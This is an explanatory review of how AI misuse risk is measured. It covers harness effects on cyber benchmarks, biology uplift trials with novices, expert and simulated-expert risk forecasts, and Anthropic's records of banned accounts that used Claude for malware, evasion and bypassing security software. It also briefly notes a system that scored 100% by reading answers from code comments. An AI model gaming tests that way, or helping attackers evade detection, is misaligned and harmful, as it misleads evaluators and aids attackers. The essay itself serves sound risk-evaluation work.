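Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software because it wanted to measure their "native capability". When it then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness, the model "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 5, fifteenth in the table with 13 points, and says "plumbing" closed a 67-point gap. That goes a little too far, since Booz Allen published no score for Sonnet with the harness. But if the claim is even roughly right, a model's rank in the table is a bad guide to what somebody could do with it. Booz Allen did not test any Chinese or open-weight model with an optimised harness, so we don't know how much one would improve them, and open-weight models cannot be withdrawn once released.

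A much smaller experiment shows how a model can get credit for work done by its harness. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it. They then searched it with a system built around a language model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The system also included rules for spotting risky code patterns, handmade test inputs, a step that tidied up the labels, and a standard tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. The full system found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

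Next, the team switched off the pattern rules, the handmade inputs and the label-tidying. A flaw now counted only if the model wrote an input that made the program crash or pointed to the right line of code. The model found none of the nine flaws by causing a crash and two by citing the right line. In the full system, it had been credited with one find, which another component had already caught. The full system's score of nine out of nine therefore mostly reflected conventional software rather than the model's ability.

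The nine-to-zero comparison is slightly unfair to the model. One of the planted flaws was a password written into the code, which doesn't make a program crash, so the crash test could hardly have credited it. A comparison of nine to two is more favourable to the model, but the gap is still large. Riegler and colleagues also acknowledge that they had refined the system against these same nine flaws through five versions, so the perfect score is little evidence of how it would perform on other software. An early version scored 100% by reading the answers from comments in the code. Because the model was so small, the harness had to contribute nearly everything, and the experiment can't show how much each would contribute with a model like Mythos.

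For stronger models, Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison on 89 command-line tasks in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of the tasks, depending on the harness. Part of that spread may only mean that some harnesses are bad. *Terminal-Bench 2*, a benchmark of general command-line work that also has 89 tasks, has produced narrower ranges. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected public results in which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% with one harness and 80.2% with another. The submitters chose their own settings, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

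*When Agents Fail* (2026) describes a more systematic test of four models on four harnesses. For one model, MiniMax, the choice between two of the harnesses made a difference of 18 percentage points. The best harness also differed from model to model, so ranking models on a single harness favours those that happen to suit it. This applies to Booz Allen's test too, because its bare command line is also a very plain harness.

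A score therefore describes the combination of model and harness, and which combination to test depends on the question. A tester can use the same simple harness to compare this year's model with last year's, but estimating what an attacker could do requires the best harness available, and someone will probably find a better one later. With open weights, testers can measure how much better harnesses matter. GLM-5.2 will be the same model in 2028, so if it scores higher on the same tasks with the harnesses available then, the improvement will not have come from the model.

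## Testing people with AI help: the biology trials of 2026

A user affects what a model achieves much as a harness does, since the same model may accomplish a lot with one person and very little with another. A test of the model alone leaves the user out. It also ignores what the user could have done anyway, and uplift depends on both:

uplift = P(success with AI and the internet) − P(success with the internet only)

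Here P is a person's chance of completing the task. A model's benchmark score, such as o3's on virology troubleshooting, measures neither term.

A randomised controlled trial estimates novices' success rates with and without AI. Researchers randomly assign each novice to work with AI or with ordinary internet access only, set everyone the same tasks and compare the results. If people chose for themselves, the AI users might be keener or more able than the rest. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and statistics can estimate how large those are likely to be.

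In February 2026 two teams published controlled studies of novices doing biology. One found a large benefit from AI, and the other found no clear benefit on its main measure.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Each could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were much shorter.

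The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and videos. The AI group could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone had four hours of general training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

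The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the "core sequence", a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts.

Before the trial began, the team put the main outcome and the planned comparison on record (pre-registration), which stops researchers from picking whichever outcome looks best afterwards. The people who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The team changed some rules during the trial, and afterwards it lowered the threshold for virus production fivefold. It made that change before anyone analysing the results knew who had used AI, so there was little opportunity to favour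 either group.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%).

| Task | Internet group | AI group | Ratio of success rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
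| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no difference. Cell growing came closest to a clear result. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant gap. This is weaker evidence than a significant result would normally be, because people dropped out after the random assignment and those who stayed may have differed between the groups. The team also compared several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a fluke. Still, AI users finished the cell task about six days sooner on average.

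Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has passed the first three. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. The team added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the pre-registered comparison. I think these results support a modest benefit at most.

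### Fifty-seven people and eight benchmarks

The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used tasks done entirely on a computer, or "in silico". The data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio led the study, which had two cohorts. Ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without.

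The tasks came from eight benchmarks. Six were sets of questions, 206 in all, on subjects such as virology troubleshooting and molecular biology techniques. The other two involved coding or a long design problem. Participants had at least an hour and a half per question and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are odds ratios (odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Starting from 5% accuracy, multiplying the odds by 4.16 gives about 18%. The interval corresponds to accuracy of 12% to 27%, which is a large gain even at the low end.

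| Benchmark | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | AI alone | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% on average | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | – | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model | – |
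| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had 90 minutes or more, so the result shows that novices with AI can outscore experts who have much less time.

The question results also depend heavily on ten people. Most of the written-task participants were in-person staff. Some participants across the two cohorts had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, and may have got more out of the models than an ordinary novice would. A few participants found benchmark questions posted in full online, so the team stopped collecting data for Humanity's Last Exam early.

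Long-Form Virology was the only benchmark where AI did not help. Participants had received the published paper behind the task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because nobody had to search for the right source. If so, some of the uplift on the other benchmarks came from finding information faster. A section of the instructions was also accidentally left out of the human version of the task, so this benchmark is weak evidence for any conclusion.

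### The same models, different results

Both teams gave participants o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between model generations cannot explain much of the disagreement. Part of it arises because a low starting score can multiply more than a high one. In the laboratory, 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even perfect AI help could have raised that rate only 1.8-fold, whereas a 5% score on a set of questions could in principle rise twentyfold.

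Laboratory work also demands more than answering questions, because someone who knows the right answer must still carry out the procedure, keep the samples uncontaminated and notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how a technique should look.

Biologists call this practical know-how tacit knowledge, and they disagree about how much a lack of it protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. The trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than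 half the internet group taught themselves. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence, and none of the participants had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

Novices may also fail to draw out what a model knows. On most of the benchmarks with comparable results, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with AI, so some people must have rejected good answers or asked poor questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found a similar gap in medicine. Models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The medical trial, which had 1,298 participants, used older models, including GPT-4o, so the exact gap may not apply to current ones.

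In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. However, neither the amount of AI use nor the number of images uploaded predicted success at growing cells.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on DNA assembly, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before starting the manual work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but only 12 completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

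However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. Dividing the 12 successes by 29 instead of 56 raises the success rate from 21% to 41%. The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so 41% probably overestimates the whole group's manual skill. Still, many people failed at a step that a model could in principle have done entirely on a computer. This also matters for the main result, because DNA assembly was part of the core sequence and was the only task on which the AI group did worse.

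Benchmarks can close some of this gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, partly because figures selected for scientific papers may be too clear. This makes it a better test of whether a model can interpret messy results, but it does not test novices working with the model.

### What nine successes can show

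The laboratory trial's main comparison rests on nine successes, five without AI and four with it. One more success in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.99. The confidence interval, 0.24 to 2.62, is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. The table applies some possible effects to the internet group's success rate of 6.6%.

| True effect of AI on completing the core sequence | AI group's true success rate | Inside the interval? |
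|---|---|---|
| Cuts success by three quarters | 1.6% | Yes, barely |
| Halves it | 3.3% | Yes |
| No effect | 6.6% | Yes |
| Doubles it | 13% | Yes |
| Triples it | 20% | No |
| Multiplies it by five | 33% | No |

The trial's results are therefore consistent with AI making no difference, but also with a doubling or a halving. They are good evidence against a tripling.

The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. The tasks were far harder than pilot tests had suggested. At the observed success rate, Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have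 needed 13 to reach statistical significance.

The trial contradicted expectations about the gain in percentage points, but not about the ratio of success rates. The plan assumed that AI would roughly double success, as did a separate group of experts and forecasters, who predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial's interval for the ratio includes a doubling. But its interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, which excludes both the 22-point gain assumed in the plan and the 15-point gain predicted by the group. This is reason for reassurance about how many more people could complete the work with AI, at least for those models and those eight weeks. The trial is much less informative about how much AI multiplies a small chance of success.

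A larger trial would help, but at these success rates, by a rough calculation, it would need about 350 people per group to reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. It may be more practical to give participants more time, or to make the main outcome how far they get instead of whether they finish.

### Best evidence, old models

Hong and colleagues published their trial on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. By December, the models available at the start of the trial were more than a year and a half old. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models launched while it was running. Participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial but had little time to use either.

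One response is that the result is still the best evidence available. The trial was the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind, used blind scoring and a pre-registered outcome, and measured people doing physical work. The argument that newer models must give novices a large advantage in the laboratory because they score higher on tests relies on a kind of inference that looked convincing in 2025 but then led to poor predictions.

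The opposing view is that the trial tested systems people have already replaced. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts, and that the older models handled badly written requests much worse. By a rough calculation, about 25 people in the AI group would have completed the task instead of 12 if all 60 who requested materials for DNA assembly had received correct advice and then succeeded at the generous rate of 41%. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group.

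This is a good reason to expect more uplift from current models, but it doesn't measure that uplift. The evidence that the advice has improved comes from testing models, and people could still ignore good advice or carry it out badly. I would not use the 2025 result as reassurance about a 2026 model, or the improved advice as proof of danger.

The AI group's results need replacing whenever models improve substantially, but the internet group's results don't depend on any model, so they should remain a useful guide to what novices can do without AI. METR counts this baseline among the trial's main contributions because experts had previously disagreed about it.

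The METR post proposes running such trials about every six months to check the quicker benchmarks that developers use in between. Money is apparently less of an obstacle than finding skilled staff. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, and adding another model to an existing trial would be fairly cheap. But the trial occupied four people for over a year. The proposal also depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, so it does not work for open-weight models.

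Even a trial done soon after a model's release may underestimate what the model will eventually let people do, because the results depend on users' current skill as well as on the model. Users and the makers of supporting software may need months to learn how to get the most from a new model.

### Newer trials on paper

Two later studies tested people's plans and involved no laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a large study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Participants with limited training wrote plans for hypothetical attacks, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model.

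The study measured two kinds of help separately. One group wrote plans with the model from the start, which showed how much it helped people who had no plan yet. Another group wrote plans using public tools, then revised them with the model on a second day. Because nobody revised a plan without the model, some of any improvement could have come from the extra day. An internet-only group that also revised its plans on a second day would have fixed this.

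Some plans written with the model earned expert-level ratings for instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift over public tools only in the radiological domain, not in biology. They defined the required improvement and the comparison group in advance, which should make later studies easier to compare with theirs.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a narrower test of whether an early version of the company's Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, which was already available. This measures marginal risk, but without an internet-only group it can't show how much either model adds to ordinary searching. The result was not statistically significant. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's combined total, so the comparison depended largely on which group that person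 was in. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are still at an early stage.

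## Turning expert judgement into numbers: cyber risk models and biorisk forecasts

Even a perfect laboratory trial would measure only how many novices can finish a task, not how many people want to do it for real, how often they would try, or how much damage they would cause if they succeeded. Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs estimates of all of these, and most can come only from expert judgement. The expert rankings of 2021 to 2024 turned that judgement into scores without units. In two studies from 2025, experts instead estimated real-world quantities, annual damage in dollars and the annual probability of an epidemic.

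### Nine attacks and four factors

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, broke the damage from a type of cyberattack into four factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The team, led by the nonprofit SaferAI, built nine such models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from hobbyists sending phishing emails to the most capable state agencies conducting espionage. The team designed two pairs of models to differ mainly in the size of the victim, to test whether AI helps attackers move up to bigger targets, and the results were mixed.

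To estimate the probability of success, the team divided each attack into tactics from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every one. The overall probability is the chance of succeeding at the first tactic, times the chance of succeeding at the second given success at the first, and so on.

For each factor, the team first estimated a baseline, the value in a world where attackers get no real benefit from AI. It used crime statistics, security companies' reports and case studies, mostly from the previous two or three years. One expert reviewed each model. The data were poor because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

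A small example shows why it helps to separate the factors. Suppose AI improves each of them by 30%.

| Factor (all figures invented) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 130 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 26 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6.5% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $260,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $57 million |

The expected damage nearly triples when all four factors rise by 30%, because 1.3⁴ is about 2.9, even though no single change looks alarming. The increase in the chance of success could come from even smaller changes. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 55% chance of succeeding at each, the whole attack succeeds about 5% of the time. With a 58% chance at each step, it succeeds 6.6% of the time.

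Errors multiply in the same way. Experts who overestimate all four factors by 30% will overestimate the damage by a factor of 2.9. If errors of that size are independent, some will cancel out, and the total will typically be off by a factor of about 1.7. The size of the total error therefore depends a good deal on whether someone who is too pessimistic about one factor is also too pessimistic about the rest.

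### Fifty estimates from each expert

Murray and colleagues gave the experts tasks from two benchmarks as evidence of what AI can do. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws. The team chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. Experts assumed that attackers had an AI system able to solve a given task, then estimated the factor in question.

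Repeating the question for harder and harder tasks produces a curve that links benchmark performance to risk. This reduces study lag, because when a better model comes out, anyone can find its level on the curve without going back to the experts. However, the curve ends once a model can solve every task.

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a modified Delphi study, and nine accepted. The experts worked on only one of the nine models, ransomware against small businesses. Each was asked for 50 estimates, covering ten factors with five tasks per factor. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They also wrote down their reasons.

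They then met online to discuss their disagreements. Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) ran the discussion. Afterwards, each expert gave a second and final set of estimates privately, so that nobody had to give way to a confident colleague in public.

The team combined the answers by fitting a probability distribution to each estimate and running a Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many runs, the computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Because each run uses only one expert's estimates, the final range reflects the possibility that a pessimist is right about every factor.

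The simulation also avoids the common mistake of treating best guesses as averages. People asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which can be far below the average. Suppose (again with invented numbers) an expert thinks there are most likely 100 criminal groups but could be anywhere from 50 to 600. For quantities like this, the team used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, which here gives 175. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would miss that difference in every factor.

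Some answers suggest the experts found the exercise difficult. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task, however hard. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should arguably have given wider ranges, but not all did. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

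### Simulated experts

The nine models required thousands of estimates, far more than the experts had time to make. Murray and colleagues therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts gave only one round of estimates because a second round had made little difference in early experiments.

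Human and simulated experts both estimated the values in the small-business ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps also multiply, so if three quantities are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were much higher, in some cases more than ten times as high.

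The human and simulated experts started from the same baseline figures, and a probability cannot exceed 100%, so their close agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but one model played all five, so their opinions were hardly independent. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said it could solve the easier ones too.

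This matters because the study's main results depend mostly on the simulated experts. In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and overall it was higher still with a system that could solve all the benchmark tasks. No single factor explained the increases across the models. Expected damage rose most for phishing by hobbyists, which is plausible because language models write good emails. But neither benchmark tests deception, so the phishing estimates depend on what Claude already assumed about AI and very little on the evidence it was given.

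The two exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, where expected damage appeared to fall. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might mislead such skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the example of the criminal groups, lowering the upper limit from 600 to 200 reduces the mean from 175 to 108, even though the most likely value is still 100. Some of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from how Claude expresses uncertainty.

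Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders do not respond to it, which pushes the estimates up. The models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and may give too little weight to rare, enormous losses, which pushes the estimates down. The team also acknowledges a risk of anchoring, because experts who review a finished baseline will probably stay closer to its numbers than they would if they started from scratch. Having several experts build their own models and then reconcile them would avoid this, but it would take more resources.

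### The risk of an epidemic in 2028

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Among the experts, 59% had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The participants estimated the annual probability in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They estimated this probability directly, without dividing it into factors, and then again under various assumptions, including 13 about what AI would be able to do by early 2026.

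| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Strangely, the median risk is slightly lower if half of all non-experts can make influenza virus than if a model does well on a test, although the first scenario sounds much more dangerous. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have assumed that a model good enough to pass the test could also do much else. Either way, the second digit of these numbers means little. The fivefold increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is the more useful result, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

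The reassuring 0.4% depends on frontier models having closed weights, as well as on measures against tricking models into giving harmful answers and a legal duty for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Closed weights cannot be taken for granted, with open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones in 2026, at least in cybersecurity.

### A threshold already passed

The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which Zhang and colleagues also gave to novices. Its makers developed the 322 questions with 57 virologists and designed them to be hard to answer with a web search, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute study thought that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that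 OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The model scored 43.8%, about twice the average for individual virologists, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

The superforecasters were also wrong by five years or more about something that was only months away, which is a serious error. A likely cause is outdated experience. For example, a biologist who found a chatbot useless a year earlier had good evidence about that model, but better models had since become available.

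Although the condition has been met, a later survey suggests that experts do not now put the risk at 1.5%. At least four months after o3 had matched the virologists on the test, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a very similar event. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Perhaps few of them had heard about the result, or they had decided that the test mattered less than people had thought. A conditional forecast records what people expect to believe if something happens, and they often react differently when it does.

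The later survey was mainly meant to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial, so that Parry and colleagues could compare the forecasts with what happened. The virologists were the least accurate. Their median forecast was that 30% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small and the differences between them uncertain, but knowing the laboratory work well did not help the virologists judge how hard a beginner would find it.

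In one study, a model passed a test sooner than forecasters expected, and in the other, forecasters overestimated how much models would help people. Adjusting all expert estimates of AI capability up or down would make one of these errors worse.

### A quicker survey

A simpler method is to survey many people once and publish the percentages. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI and the Future of National Security* for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They invited 350 people and got 111 responses between 30 April and 15 July. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government. The team recruited through professional contacts and those contacts' recommendations, and acknowledged that this probably favoured people who already considered AI an important issue.

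The 42 people who answered the optional cybersecurity questions were most worried about AI that finds vulnerabilities and turns them into weapons. Among them, 52% called this a critical risk and 90% called it critical or high. Of the 25 people who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, 13 (52%) thought AI favoured attackers over defenders and three (12%) thought the opposite.

Only 16% of all respondents, or about 18 people, gave cybersecurity as a main area of expertise, so many of the 42 in the cybersecurity group were presumably answering questions outside their speciality. The survey report nevertheless describes the group as mostly experts in that field.

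The survey was much faster than a Delphi study and drew on more people. It came out in September, two months after the last response. However, it had no second round. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the years by which very advanced AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, 17 respondents gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10% chance by 2035 but a 50% chance by 2032. The team kept the middle year and discarded the other two without contacting the respondents. In a Delphi study, the respondents could have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

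The answers are also hard to use in a calculation. Two people who both choose "critical" may be thinking of very different amounts of damage, and no later event could show that either was wrong.

### Why ask experts at all?

Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a controlled trial in which half of a country's spies use AI against real targets. Attackers' motives cannot be tested either, but people who have investigated criminals for years have at least some basis for guessing how many would switch to a new kind of attack if it became easier.

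Experts can also identify bottlenecks that a test designer has left out. One respondent told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that designing a pathogen mattered far less than being able to grow, store and spread it. A benchmark of biological knowledge would not measure those later stages. For catastrophes that have never happened, experts' reasoning about similar events may be the only evidence available.

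Experts in a small field share much of their evidence. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* used a simple model, based on historical cases and expert estimates, to assess biological risk. It estimated that if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were similar. The increase is also similar to the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but all these people know the same few historical cases, so they could easily be wrong together.

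Forecasts of very rare events are also nearly impossible to score. If the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore favour the lower estimate only slightly, and the AI models in question would be long out of use by then.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that vague judgements are no easier to check and that numbers can at least be corrected. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to the cyber study, gives the example of a prediction that AI will increase damage tenfold. If losses stay flat the next year, it is clear that something in the model needs attention. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to check. Dividing the estimate into factors also helps, because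 experts who disagree about the total can find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the chance of success.

The virology forecast supports this reply. It had a date and a defined threshold, so researchers could show within months that it was wrong, whereas people could still argue about Mirsky and colleagues' "the next few years" long afterwards. Some forecasters also revised their estimates after the laboratory trial. Of the 65 who answered Parry and colleagues a second time, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, perhaps partly through conformity, since the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results.

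But correction works best for the parts of a forecast that can be checked soon. Parry and colleagues looked at whether the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately judged the epidemic risk differently. Before learning the results, these 15 gave a median estimate of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. That gap is small compared with the disagreement within the group, where the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

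## Incident evidence: company misuse records and two false readings

The cyber risk models depend on how many criminals use AI and what they use it for, which Murray and colleagues had to estimate by asking real and simulated experts. AI companies can find some of this information in their own logs. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of its misuse records that was far more detailed than Google's description of the 12,000 records behind its cyberattack tests.

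### From 832 accounts to 13,873 actions

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned others in the same period, but the paper includes only accounts with enough detail to classify.

The team summarised what each account did, picked out the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK, the MITRE catalogue that Mirsky and colleagues used to organise their search. This produced 13,873 observed actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 steps of an attack. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

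| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers wanted help preparing an attack, and few used Claude to move around inside a victim's network. This may reflect what they wanted, but the records also end when Anthropic bans an attacker, so they can't show whether someone caught writing malware would later have used Claude inside a network.

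### A score that adds instead of multiplying

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- threat, up to 35 points, for malicious intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection
- vulnerability, up to 35 points, for how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface was
- impact, up to 30 points, for actual or potential consequences

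Claude itself graded the attackers' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. Anthropic's classifiers and investigators judged the impact.

Security analysts traditionally multiply scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added the scores instead because they did not want to overlook an account with a zero, such as that of someone who has built working malware but has no known victim. In an invented example, that account gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, for a total of 60. The account of an attacker who did serious damage could also total 60, with 15, 20 and 25.

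This is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate first. It is less suitable for measuring a trend in harm, because the average score can rise without any increase in damage. Guru and colleagues warn that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The scores also don't measure uplift, because they involve no comparison with what the attacker could have done without Claude. The team nevertheless sometimes uses the word "uplift" when interpreting them.

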